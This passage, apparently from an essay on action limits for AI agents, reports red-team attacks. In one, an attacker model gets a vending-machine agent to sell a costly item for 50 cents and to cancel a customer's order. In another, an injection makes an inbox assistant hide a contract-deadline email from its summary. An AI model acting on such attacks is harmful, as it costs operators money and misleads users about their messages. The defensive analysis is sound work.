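
A limit may also be too loose to matter. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red attack a vending machine that a language-model agent runs in OpenAI's office. The agent could not set a price below 50 cents, but GPT-Red got it to offer an item worth over 100 dollars at that price, so the limit reduced the loss by only 50 cents. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented the loss on that sale, but it would not have stopped GPT-Red's other successful attack, which cancelled another customer's order.

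Removing the wrong actions can do harm too. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary chose which actions to take away from policies trained by self-play. In a family of small poker games, this hurt the policies 2.2 times as much as random removal in the simplest version and 4.8 times as much in the largest. Further training did not repair the damage. The paper recommends preserving a policy's choices at the decisions that matter most, instead of counting how many actions remain. The mechanism that blocks actions also needs protection, since an attacker who can change its settings can use it to attack the policy.

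The hardest cases are those in which the harmful action is part of the assistant's job. In one scenario from the competition, an assistant checked a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attack made it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Without permission to mark messages as read, the assistant could still have left the email out. No list of permitted actions can prevent such an omission when the assistant's task is to decide what to mention.
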